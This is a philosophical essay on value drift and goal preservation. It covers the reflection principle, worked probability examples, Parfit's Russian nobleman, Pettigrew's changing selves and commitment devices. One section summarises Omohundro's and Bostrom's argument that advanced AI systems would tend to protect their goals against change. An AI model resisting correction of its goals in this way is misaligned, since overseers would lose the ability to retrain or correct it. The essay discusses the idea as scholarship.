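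That advice would be awkward for Hannah. If she were certain that at 45 she would care half as much about strangers as she does now, she would have to start caring half as much today to avoid conflict with her future self, which would mean giving in to the drift twenty years early.

### Exceptions to the principle

In 1991, David Christensen gave one of the best-known counterexamples to the reflection principle, which Briggs (2009) retells in *Distorted Reflection*. A drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone knows she will take the drug, then by the reflection principle she should already be 99% confident that she can fly, even though going to take a drug is no evidence that she can.

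Briggs sorts the counterexamples into six kinds, most of them from earlier writers. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal. Later she will remember only that she has spaghetti about one evening in ten, so she will put the chance that she had it tonight at 10%. She should not start to doubt that she is eating spaghetti. In Patrick Maher's example, a magician, Persi, is so eloquent that he can convince his friend that he knows how a coin landed, even when Persi is guessing.

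Briggs's own example is the closest to Hannah's situation. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at William James University, where every professor is a voluntarist about belief (roughly, someone who thinks people can choose what to believe). She expects life there will probably make her a theist, but her decision to enrol is not evidence that God exists.

Some apparent counterexamples support the principle. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small university who believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs argues that she should lower her confidence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, provided that she expects the evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly. Likewise, if Hannah knew that a library held a sound argument against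 her view, she shouldn't remain confident just because she hadn't read it yet.

Van Fraassen has two replies to the troublesome cases. First, he compares a drugged mind to one that has ceased to exist. Someone who will only be repeating what a hypnotist planted in her has no later opinions of her own to defer to, just as someone who will be dead has none. Second, he appeals to integrity. He imagines a scientist who has helped to prove that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, the view that everything is physical. The scientist is not a materialist, but he finds that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks that the scientist, now that he has been warned, should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than predict his conversion as he might predict going grey.

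Hannah could make the same resolution, but it may not help her much. A warning did not help the people who judged the blue and purple dots. The comparison with drugs and hypnosis doesn't fit her very well either, because at 45 she would be lucid and able to argue for her new opinions. Van Fraassen places fatigue, alcohol and infatuation somewhere between the clearly pathological and the clearly reasonable. Ten years among like-minded colleagues probably belongs there too.

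*A non-factualist defense of the reflection principle* (Beardman 2013) reports a general consensus that the reflection principle, read as a claim about the authority of one's future self, doesn't apply to people who aren't ideal thinkers. Beardman agrees but argues that the consensus misses the principle's real point. Hannah isn't an ideal thinker, so she needs a rule that allows for this.

Briggs supplies one. The original principle holds for a person who is certain of two things: that she will revise her beliefs exactly as her evidence warrants, and that the evidence will be true. For everyone else there is a correction:

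P_now(H given P_later(H) = r) = r − D

D is how far she expects her later confidence to exceed what her evidence will support, averaged over the different ways she might become that confident. It is negative if she expects to be too cautious. With the flying drug, D is the whole difference between 99% and her present confidence, so subtracting it from 99% gives her present confidence. With Persi, D is small. Suppose he knows how the coin landed nine times out of ten and guesses the rest of the time. When he reports heads, he will be right 95% of the time, but his friend will be completely convinced. D is therefore 5 percentage points, and the friend should now be 95% confident of heads on the supposition that Persi will convince him of it.

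### The new job

Hannah is 25 and is 20% confident that strangers count less than neighbours. She is about to join a firm where everyone thinks giving abroad is naive. If the job persuades her, she will be 90% confident. Suppose she could now read a page from the diary she will keep at 45. It says that the job did persuade her, but gives no arguments. How confident she should be now depends on what kind of influence the job is.

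At one sort of firm, newcomers absorb the local opinion whatever its merits, and there is an 80% chance that Hannah will come round whether the claim is true or false. Think of 100 possible futures. Given her present confidence, the claim is true in 20 of them and false in 80. The job persuades her in 16 of the 20 and in 64 of the 80, which makes 80 futures in all. The claim is true in 16 of those 80, or 20%, so the diary has told her nothing about strangers. As a formula:

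(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.2

At another firm, people argue carefully and drop a view when they find it is wrong. There the chance of persuasion is 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The job again persuades her in 16 of the 20 futures in which the claim is true, but in only 16 of the 80 in which it is false. It is true in half of the futures in which the job persuades her:

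(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

She should therefore move from 20% to 50% when she reads the diary. She shouldn't adopt her later self's 90%, because even at this firm she expects to end up more confident than she ought to be. Moving to 90% would be justified only if the influence were 36 times as likely to persuade her when the claim is true as when it is false.

| Kind of influence | Chance of persuasion if the claim is true | Chance of persuasion if it is false | What she should think on reading the diary | Overshoot (D) |
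|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers absorb the local opinion | 80% | 80% | 20% | 70 points |
| Colleagues argue carefully | 80% | 20% | 50% | 40 points |
| Almost never persuades people of falsehoods | 72% | 2% | 90% | none |

These results apply only once she knows that the job will persuade her. Before she reads the diary, she should stay at 20% in every row. At the firm with careful colleagues, there is a 32% chance that she will be persuaded, which should raise her confidence to 50%, and a 68% chance that she won't be, which should lower it to about 6%. The weighted average is still 20%, so she doesn't need to change her mind before taking a job that may teach her something.

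The example also helps answer why a 25-year-old should get to judge. Hannah is judging how reliable the influence is, and she can do this while staying open to its conclusion. She thinks the claim about strangers is probably false, but she would become 50% or even 90% confident in it if she learned that a good enough process was going to convince her. She uses her present standards to decide how much to trust the job because she has no others.

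The percentages are hard to find. If there are moral truths, they are presumably the same everywhere, so nobody can compare firms in a world where strangers count less with firms in a world where they don't. The percentages describe how closely Hannah thinks persuasion and truth go together at this firm, which she has to work out indirectly. She can ask whether her colleagues offer arguments or only jokes, and whether outsiders with nothing to gain find the arguments convincing. She can also use the test of content as a clue, by asking whether the firm would have brought newcomers round to the opposite opinion just as easily. If so, the two percentages are probably close together, and the job is more like the flying drug than the library.

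The method is weaker if Hannah's standards themselves need correcting. In Briggs's university example, the agnostic may see the university as a trap that will ruin her judgment, as an education that will teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, or as a mixture of the two. She should defer to her later self if she sees it as an education, only in part if she sees it as a mixture, and not at all if she sees it as a trap. Briggs admits that this treatment can't cover an education that would give her good reason to question the basic rule for revising beliefs. Hannah has a milder version of this problem, because if she is wrong about what makes a moral argument good, she will also be wrong about how far her colleagues' arguments would lead her astray.

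### Without an independent truth

An anti-realist can't fill in the table as it stands, because two of its columns depend on whether the claim is true, and she doesn't think there is a moral fact that makes it true. She still wants to distinguish the careful firm from the conformist one.

Hannah can do the same arithmetic with a different claim. She can replace "strangers count less" with "I would think that strangers count less if I were perfectly wise and informed", then ask how likely the job is to persuade her if the new claim is true, and how likely if it is false. This is roughly how Gloor uses idealized values.

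In many cases this works well. Carlsmith describes a woman who feels passionately about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend and fit in. She would reject the feeling if she understood where it came from, so a better-informed version of her would not share it. Hannah's silence at the office, and the opinion that grew out of it, look much the same.

The substitution works only if there is a definite answer to what the wiser Hannah would think. Carlsmith raises doubts about this by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enormous Carlsmith knows everything, and he shows the ordinary one his ideal world, which is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain what is good about it in terms a human brain could grasp. He says it is a little like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, but it probably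 isn't conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and the enormous one warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

If there were an independent truth about value, the enormous Carlsmith might be seeing it. Without one, the only question is whether the process that produced him was a good way to work out what the ordinary Carlsmith values, or turned him into an alien with the same name. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a process to trust and finds problems with all of them.

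The obvious candidate for a test that doesn't refer to the person's attitudes is full information. A man who takes his puppy to the park because he wants it to be happy would stop if he knew it was a simple robot with no feelings. Knowing the facts saves him from a mistake about how to get what he wants. If there are no moral facts, then someone who knows all the other facts has nothing left to discover.

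But people also have conflicts that facts don't resolve. Suppose Hannah thinks that it would be wrong to let a child drown in front of her to save an expensive coat, that it is fine to buy the coat instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. She has to give up one of these opinions, and learning more facts won't determine which. Someone could add requirements to the process, such as empathy, a calm mood or a preference for simple principles, but each of these is already a judgment about what matters that doesn't follow from the facts. Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. One can imagine turning an ant into a godlike mind, but it would be odd to think that this mind's wishes determine what the ant truly values.

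**By the person's actual attitudes.** Hannah could use whatever way of reflecting she now favours, which would at least be her own. But she may be torn between several, or her preference may depend on which books she happens to have read. It is also unclear why her opinions about how to reflect should overrule her other opinions. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a woman wants her co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't want this. Most people would side with the wish, but both are her desires, and it isn't obvious why a desire about desires should take priority.

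Another problem is that Hannah could never be mistaken about the process. If her favoured way of reflecting led her to give up something she cherished, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed. The young man from the sect needs to be able to question his way of reflecting even more than she does.

**By the person's idealized attitudes.** One test is whether he would choose a different process if he were wiser, but applying it requires knowing which process would make him wiser. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. A weaker test is whether people who go through a process recommend it afterwards. The egoist novel passes that test, and so would most forms of brainwashing.

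Adding more checks doesn't help much. Suppose ten copies of Hannah think for a thousand years while another ten examine every step. She could still ask for a hundred copies, or for someone to examine the examiners. If the process were only a way to find an independent truth, people could stop checking once it was reliable enough. But here the result of the process is supposed to *be* the standard, so any stopping point looks arbitrary.

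### A procedure one trusts

An anti-realist might give up on finding the ideal process and say that a change is learning if the person who changed would endorse it by a procedure she trusts. This definition is incomplete because the procedure she trusts can also change. The altruist trusts one procedure before she reads the novel and another afterwards, so she still needs a way to tell whether that change was learning or drift.

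In practice, Hannah can still decide at 25 which ways of changing her mind she trusts, before she knows where they would lead. She might trust a process in which she hears the best case on both sides, talks to people whom foreign aid has helped and people whom it has failed, and takes a few years to decide. This helps because she can later compare that process with how her views actually changed. It also makes her less able to pick a process because she likes its result, whereas at 45, with a mortgage to pay, she might be more lenient about which processes she accepts.

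She also doesn't need to find the one correct procedure if the plausible ones agree. Carlsmith expects his possible idealized selves to differ about some things, perhaps very strange ones, but he doubts that more than a few would devote their lives to eating bricks. Similarly, it is hard to think of a procedure Hannah would trust that would lead her to approve of falling silent at lunch and then adopting her colleagues' opinion without noticing. Nearly all of them would lead her to approve of several years spent testing serious arguments, and both results would be the same however many copies of her did the checking.

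The novel and the pleasure machine are different, because the procedures she might reasonably trust give conflicting answers about them. Some involve reading every book and trying every experience, while others involve avoiding anything likely to overwhelm her judgment. On an anti-realist view, there may be no fact about whether those changes are learning or drift until she decides which procedure to trust, and Carlsmith concludes that a person has to create herself in part by such choices. A realist thinks the novel's readers are either mistaken about egoism or not, but a realist still has to decide whether to open the book, using whatever procedure she trusts at the time.

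## Why and how people protect their present goals

Suppose Hannah concludes that working at the firm where everyone jokes about donating abroad would change her mind in a way she doesn't trust. She could take the job anyway and hope to keep her view. Before she tries to protect that view, she needs a reason to care what she will value at 45. According to one argument, simply having a goal already gives her that reason.

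### The argument for goal preservation

Hannah has to judge possible futures by her present goals, since she has no others. If she still cares about strangers at 45, she will probably do more for them than if she has stopped caring. The future in which she stops caring is therefore worse by her present goals, so she has a reason to prevent it.

The argument also applies to bad goals. A miser who expects to mellow has the same reason to guard against becoming generous. Hannah wants strangers to be better off, and her future concern for them will help bring this about, so she has a reason to protect that concern even if she doesn't value it for its own sake.

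The best-known statements of the argument are about machines. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk based on that paper, Omohundro (2009) explains why such a system would tend to protect its utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then works against its original goal, which is worse than merely failing to achieve it.

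In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument under the name "goal-content integrity". He limits it to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, because an intelligent agent will readily change its other goals as it learns. Hannah, for example, has a reason to keep caring about strangers, but not to keep supporting a charity that turns out not to work. Bostrom also suggests that keeping its goals could matter more to a software agent than surviving. The agent loses little when one copy shuts down if another copy will pursue the same goal just as well. Somewhat similarly, if Hannah cares only about results, she would have much less reason to worry about losing interest in giving if she knew that a friend would take over.

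The strength of her reason depends on how likely she is to change, how bad the change would be by her present goals, and how hard it would be to prevent. Suppose she expects to give £3,000 a year between 45 and 65, or £60,000 in all, but thinks there is a 40% chance she will have stopped caring by 45. Her expected giving is then £36,000. A precaution that halved the chance to 20% would raise this to £48,000, so she should be willing to give up as much as £12,000 of giving for it. But this calculation counts every change of mind as a loss, and some changes would come from learning. Whether protection is worthwhile overall depends largely on how many changes are of that kind.

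Bostrom lists four reasons why even a machine might change its own goals. First, others may be able to see what the agent wants and decide on that basis whether to deal with it, so a trader whom nobody trusts might profit from coming to value honesty for its own sake. Second, others may care what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to please them or, if they are enemies, to frustrate them. Third, the agent may want to be motivated by certain values, such as compassion. Fourth, a goal may take up so much memory, and matter so rarely, that it isn't worth storing.

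Omohundro also mentions storage and a more aggressive version of the honest trader, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent that comes to want revenge, even when revenge harms it, may deter attackers if it can show them that the desire is real. Such changes serve the agent's original goals, but they can outlast their usefulness, since someone who has made herself vengeful will still be vengeful after her last enemy has gone.

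For people, the most important exception to protecting present goals is wanting different ones. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child. She may not care much for children now, but she expects to love her own child for its own sake. She knows that her goals will change and goes ahead anyway. If Hannah decides to become a mother, she may have to weigh her concern for strangers against her love for her child.

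### Why the argument is weaker for people

The agent in these arguments can write down its utility function and protect the record, but Hannah has only a sentence about strangers and neighbours, a habit of giving, and a feeling of unease when she walks past someone begging. These don't add up to a precise goal. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their goals drift, and suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what their goals are. Someone in that position can't easily tell whether a change would replace her goal or help her discover it.

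Hannah's goals may also conflict with each other. Omohundro gives the example of someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever, spending money on each journey without ending up better off. Omohundro expects that a system able to examine itself would remove such faults, since other agents could exploit them. Hannah has a similar fault if her opinions about the drowning child and the expensive coat conflict, and protecting all of them would preserve the contradiction. The argument for goal preservation doesn't establish which opinion she should drop, so she has to revise her opinions before she has a clear goal to preserve.

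People often want something without having a reason to keep wanting it. Someone who books a walking holiday for next summer usually wants to go only if she will still enjoy walking. If she loses interest, she can cancel the trip and nothing has gone wrong. But someone who wants her children to be safe wants them to be safe even if she later stops caring about them. By definition, a life goal is also something a person wants achieved even if she stops caring about it, but she can be mistaken about whether she has one.

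Omohundro discusses a chess-playing robot that keeps a count of its wins in an internal register. If its designers told it to make that number as large as possible, it could skip the chess and alter the number, but this would achieve nothing if they told it to win games. Hannah could ask which kind of goal she has. If she wants a clear conscience, ceasing to care about strangers would serve her as well as helping them, and with less effort, but it would not serve her at all if she wants strangers to be better off.

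So people have less to preserve than the argument suggests, and they are less sure what it is. But Hannah doesn't need a complete list of her goals to be confident about one of them. The argument applies to her to the extent that she has a goal that is reasonably clear, fits with her other values, and doesn't depend on her continuing to hold it.

### The Russian and his wife

The best-known human example of goal preservation is the Russian nobleman in Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). He is a nineteenth-century socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can't revoke without his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs. He tells her that if he loses his ideals,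 she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self. In Parfit's 1984 retelling, he calls this man his "corrupted later self".

In middle age the Russian does lose his ideals and asks his wife to revoke the document. She reminds him of her promise, and he says he releases her from it.

Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it, unless something clouds the recipient's judgment. A smoker who has made a friend promise not to give him cigarettes can't cancel the promise by pleading for one, and Odysseus's sailors were right to leave him tied to the mast while the Sirens sang. But the middle-aged Russian is calm and thinking clearly. Parfit thinks his wife might still reasonably feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and in her view that man is no longer there to release her.

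This depends on a view about what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit compares people to nations. Once historians have described how much of England's population and political system survived the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact about whether it was still the same nation. He suggests that a person's survival likewise consists in links such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. When few of these links remain, it may be more accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self. Parfit claims only that this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible.

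Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the idea of separate selves hurts the young man's case as much as it helps. On Parfit's account, a promise can bind only the self who makes it. If the older man is a different self, then the younger one has tried to give away someone else's land. The wife has aged too, so if twenty years can make her husband a different self, they can presumably do the same to her, and her new self never promised anything. The older man also keeps many of his memories and habits, which should give him some right to release her from the promise. Beck adds that if the young man's change counts as a death, his wife is now a widow, whereas the document required the consent of a wife.

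The last point is minor, but the first is serious. The older man owns the estates only because he counts as the same person as the heir, so it seems arbitrary to treat him as someone else when he asks to keep them. The young man would have a better defence if he didn't rely on separate selves. People limit their later freedom whenever they take out a mortgage or sign a long lease, and nobody thinks they are robbing a stranger. This defence shows that he may bind himself in some ways, but it doesn't explain why the young socialist's wishes about the land should outweigh those of the older landowner.

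### What one self owes another

In *The Just Soul* (2014), Jeff Sebo considers a person whose day self and night self want different things. He argues that even if morality treats the two selves as separate individuals, they are far closer to each other than either is to an unrelated person, so they may restrain each other more often, and over more matters, than they could restrain that person. This gives Hannah at 25 some licence to interfere with Hannah at 45. But the older Hannah is just as close to the younger one, so she has as much licence to undo what the younger one did.

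In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves with different values, where the present self decides for all of them. LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves* describes his comparison of the present self to the head of a university department, a post that members hold in turn. The head may favour her own projects a little but has to consider those of her colleagues.

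In his theory, the chooser gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and then averages what the selves would think of each outcome. One of his examples is Fernando, who can join a pension scheme that will donate 10% of his pension to effective charities. He can't reverse the decision. He wants to join, but he knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose that, on a common scale, Fernando now values the donations at 10 and the portraits at 4, and that his retired self will value the donations at 5 and the portraits at 8. If his present self has weight w, joining is the better choice when

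10w + 5(1 − w) > 4w + 8(1 − w)

This is true whenever w is more than a third, so Fernando should join unless he gives his retired self at least twice as much weight as his present one.

The theory doesn't set a value for w. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and values. Fernando shares the most with his present self, so he can reasonably join. Hannah could argue for protecting her view in the same way.

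Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects by reversing Fernando's case. Fernanda wants the portraits now but knows she will want to give the money to charity when she retires. If closeness settles the matter, she should tie up the money so that her more generous self can't donate it. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to argue that Fernanda's retired self should get more weight because its values are better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, since it allows almost any weights. But then Fernando's present self has authority over the pension because giving is the better use of the money, and it matters little that he is the one choosing.

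This objection leaves Hannah in a difficult position, because she and her older self would disagree about whether her present values are better. Leaving the decision to her older self doesn't solve the problem, because if Hannah does nothing, the job and the mortgage will help shape who she becomes.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people should give weight to goals they no longer have. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who spent years practising music when she could have been with her friends. Two weeks ago she stopped wanting to be a musician, and now she wants to study physics. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours and gave up her own interests for the sake of the family's education, and hoped that Roshni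 would go to university. Roshni could reasonably count her grandmother's hopes in favour of going. Pettigrew thinks Blandine can reasonably give the same kind of weight to her younger self's wish to be a musician, since the discipline of those years helped her win the place to study physics.

Pettigrew goes further and argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices should give some weight to the wishes of whoever made them. Robert Nozick objected to similar principles on the grounds that nobody may hand a stranger a book and then seize money to pay for it. Hannah at 45 could likewise say that she never asked her younger self to live frugally. Even if Pettigrew is right, she only has to weigh her younger self's claim along with others, and she may still decide against it. Such a claim is easier to defend when it covers a tenth of a pension than when it covers a whole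 career.

### Gandhi and the pills

In the cases so far, values change all at once. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) explains why a change that comes in small steps is harder to guard against.

Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die and he knows that people would die if he took it. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still a pacifist, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

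Suppose that Gandhi, after thinking calmly, would accept five pills but no more, because below 95% he can't be sure he would still live by his ideals. Once he has taken five and is deciding about a sixth, he cares slightly less about pacifism than the original Gandhi did, and 90% doesn't seem so bad to him. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor at most five points worse than himself.

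| Reluctance of the Gandhi who is deciding | Lowest level he will accept | What the original Gandhi would think of that level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | Acceptable |
| 95% | 90% | Too low |
| 90% | 85% | Much too low |
| 5% | 0% | The result he refused $1 million to avoid |

After twenty rounds of five pills, Gandhi has $100 million and no reluctance to murder. Each choice looked acceptable to him because he compared the next level of reluctance with his current one. With his original values, he would have compared each level with 100% and stopped at 95%, but he held those values only for the first decision.

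If he sees this coming, he may decide that he has to refuse the first pill. That seems a pity, since one pill does almost no harm and the million would do a lot of good. But he can't commit in advance to stopping at five pills. After the first few, he will be less opposed to murder when he decides whether to take another.

Alexander's solution is a fence at a Schelling point, a somewhat arbitrary place that matters because everyone expects the line to fall there. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The threat of losing his possessions gives him a new reason to stop at five, whereas an oath alone changes nothing outside his head, so it has to work in another way.

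Alexander uses a computer game to show how people can protect a present goal. He means to stop playing at midnight, but when midnight comes, ten more minutes of play seem well worth losing ten minutes of sleep. He feels the same at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. It helps if he decides early in the evening that midnight is the limit. At midnight he then weighs stopping against playing all night, rather than against playing for ten more minutes, because he is unlikely to respect any other limit if he breaks this one.

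Gandhi at 95% can reason in the same way. He would like 90%, but he would hate to end up at zero. If he believes that a man who breaks one oath will break the next, his choice is between 95% and zero, so he keeps the oath. If he thinks he could swear a new oath at 90% and keep it, the first oath won't stop him. A limit therefore works better if there is no equally good one just beyond it. Taking no pills is a more obvious place to stop than taking five, and Gandhi might be wise to give up $5 million for a limit he is more likely to keep.

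Alexander says a slope is dangerous in this way when each change in the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. Hannah's giving might be like this. If she cuts it from 10% of her income to 9%, she loses little by her present standards. But she may get used to adjusting her donations when money is tight, and then 8% will seem a small step from 9%. Her case is less clear than Gandhi's, because he learns nothing from the pills, while she might have a good reason to give less. A fence at 10% would hold her back whether or not her reason was good.

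### Binding commitments and bright lines

Gandhi's friend and the Russian's document both take a choice away from the later self or make it expensive. Savoie, who counted how many of his acquaintances stayed committed to effective altruism, recommends milder versions. Someone who plans to donate her savings but hasn't chosen a charity can put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that makes it very hard to spend the money on anything except charity. She can also ask her employer to send part of her salary to a charity before it reaches her bank account. Savoie also suggests limiting career options, since a degree in development economics leaves fewer tempting alternatives than a degree in economics.

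These arrangements can fail because someone has to enforce them. Gandhi's friend may be too kind to burn his possessions, and the Russian's wife may come to prefer the estates herself. Hannah could cancel a payroll donation with a single email. But the arrangements that are hardest to undo also bind her when she has changed her mind for good reasons. A donor-advised fund is a fair compromise, because it lets her switch charities as she learns more but doesn't let her take the money back. None of these arrangements directly protects her opinion, so at 45 she could still be donating from her salary and resent it.

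A bright line is easy to set up and needs no enforcer, but it relies on Hannah noticing when she crosses it. "Give 10%" works well because the number is round and well known, and she can check it against her payslip. She would find it harder to tell if she had stopped following "Stay generous", because her idea of generosity can change as her behavior does, just as people's idea of an unethical study shifted when they saw fewer and fewer unethical ones. She can also keep to a clear line and still lose the goal it was meant to protect, for example by continuing to give 10% but sending it to her old school.

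### Resolutions

Most people who want to keep a goal simply resolve to. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms in order to hold out against desires she expects to have later. Temptation often changes what people judge to be best, as well as what they want. A man who resolved to leave the party after two drinks may sincerely think, once he has had them, that a third would do no harm. The drinks have already altered his judgment, so he does better not to reconsider. Holton argues that refusing to reconsider can be rational, because someone who habitually sticks to such resolutions will usually do better by his own standards than someone who thinks again each time. He defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily.

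But a person can also hold on to a resolution for too long. A runner who has resolved to train every day should reconsider if she breaks her ankle. Hannah's case is harder because a good argument against her view and a tempting excuse may look alike at first. She could decide in advance when she will reconsider. For example, she might revisit the question once a year, after reading the best critic she can find and talking to somebody who disagrees with that critic, and refuse to settle it over lunch at the office.

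Holton's defence also suits temptation better than drift. The man who leaves the party is glad he did the next morning, when his usual judgment has returned. If Hannah's values change for good, she may never be glad that she kept her resolution.

Two of Pettigrew's examples show why it matters whether a person's values have really changed. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always wanted to face death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values are the same as ever and that fear is interfering with them. Brenda, also an atheist, goes to the Vatican to look at the art, is overwhelmed by Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and finds God while she still expects to live for many years. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew believes that she has really changed and may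 act on her new values. If both had once resolved never to call a priest, the resolution would have served Bill well and Brenda badly, and neither could have recognized the difference from the resolution alone.

### Other people

Hannah could also announce her goal so that others help her keep it. If she signs a public pledge, her friends will expect her to keep it, and she will be embarrassed if she doesn't. They can also make plans that rely on her, as in Bostrom's case of an agent whose partners can see what it wants. But this pressure ends if she moves to a city where nobody knows about the pledge, or if her friends give up their own pledges, because she can then stop giving without explaining herself.

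Hannah can also choose whom she spends time with for the same purpose. Most of Jurczyk's interviewees evidently thought that their friends in the movement kept them from drifting. Friends may protect what Hannah believes and cares about as well as what she does, which a payroll donation can't do. But her friends may drift too, and take her with them. Their influence also fails the test of content, because the desire for approval could have kept her loyal to almost any opinion. If she thinks the firm would change her views whether or not they were right, she should admit that her old friends might preserve them whether or not they were right.

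Or she could turn the job down. Avoiding an influence is the only method that doesn't require her to resist it, which is an advantage because people misjudged blue and purple dots even when they were warned and offered money. Savoie gives related advice when he warns against spending many years building a career before doing any good with it. But most of the influences that could change Hannah's mind unfairly come mixed with ones that could teach her something. The firm may employ a thoughtful critic of foreign aid as well as several people who make jokes, and if she avoids everyone likely to disagree with her, she will miss the sound arguments too.

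### How well these methods work

The best evidence comes from experiments on saving and smoking. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, reports an experiment with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that restricted access to their own savings, and about 28% opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined it, than in a control group.

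Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried something similar with smokers in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers could deposit money for six months and lose it if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11% of those offered this contract signed it, but the whole group was 3 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer had no effect on people who declined it, the contract helped roughly a quarter of those who signed.

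So binding commitments can change what people do for about a year. But most people who relapse into smoking or spend their savings still wish they hadn't, and a commitment helps them do what they want. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on people who stop wanting to keep the commitment. In both studies, most people turned the offer down. Hannah's contemporaries might well do the same, since most of the drifters Savoie spoke to had been confident they would stay.

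The evidence on announcing a goal is less encouraging. In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues studied people who intended to do something that would bring them closer to an identity they wanted, such as law students who planned to read law journals regularly. People did less to carry out their intention when someone else took notice of it. The researchers suggested that the attention made them feel as if they already had the identity. This happened among people who were strongly committed to the identity, so the result may be worrying for someone about to announce that she is an altruist. However, these experiments lasted a week at most, and a pledge with yearly reminders and a record of donations differs from a single remark.

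The evidence on lifelong pledges consists only of records of what pledgers do. It has no control group of equally generous people who didn't sign, so nobody knows how many of Giving What We Can's pledgers would have kept giving without the pledge. The same weakness affects the evidence that being around people who share a goal helps someone keep it. The most involved effective altruists drop out less often, but they may have been the least likely to leave anyway.

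A method that controls only conduct might also help protect values. One person who replied to Savoie thought that actions usually change first and values follow. If so, a payroll donation could help Hannah keep caring about strangers, because she would still see herself as someone who gives. But it could also let her stop thinking about strangers altogether, since the money would leave her account each month regardless. A trial could compare people who give automatically with people who have to decide each time, and ask both groups ten years later how much they still care.

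## How an opinion becomes a conviction

Hannah would set up a payroll donation or turn down a job to protect her view about strangers only if she already cared about keeping it. She has many other opinions, some of them moral, that she would never think of protecting. Gloor offers an explanation of the difference in *The Life-Goals Framework* (2022), the eighth post of his series. That post is about how an aim becomes a life goal, but in the final post of the series he describes forming a conviction similarly, as partly a matter of making a moral view part of one's identity.

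### From self-image to identity

An aim first has to fit how a person already sees herself. Hannah thinks of herself as fair and dislikes contradicting herself, so the argument that distance makes no moral difference appeals to her. A friend who prides himself on loyalty might find the same argument sound but cold. Gloor suggests that some life goals attract people who like their values to form a consistent system, and that scrupulousness or a sense of the sacred can also contribute.

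It also helps if the aim brings some reward early on. When Hannah made her first donation, she felt that her life had a purpose, and the people she met through it were pleased to have her. Gloor thinks that if taking on a new identity immediately made someone worse off, she would be less likely to do the mental work of making it stable. He draws on the writer Kaj Sotala, who suggests that people come to value certain concepts for their own sake because they have been rewarded in situations that fit those concepts.

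Some brain research is consistent with this. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes a study in which devout Danish Christians prayed silently in a scanner. Brain regions that respond to rewards became more active, but only in participants who prayed regularly. Repetition may have made prayer rewarding, or people who find prayer rewarding may simply pray more.

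Next, the aim becomes part of who Hannah is. In Gloor's account, the part of the mind that makes long-term plans comes to identify with the goal more than with the needs that first made it attractive. Hannah may have started giving partly because she wanted friends and approval. Once she identifies with the goal, helping strangers becomes a separate aim, which she can pursue even when it loses her approval. At the firm where people joke about giving abroad, she would win more approval by dropping the subject and the donations. If helping strangers is now a life goal, she will look for a way to keep giving anyway.

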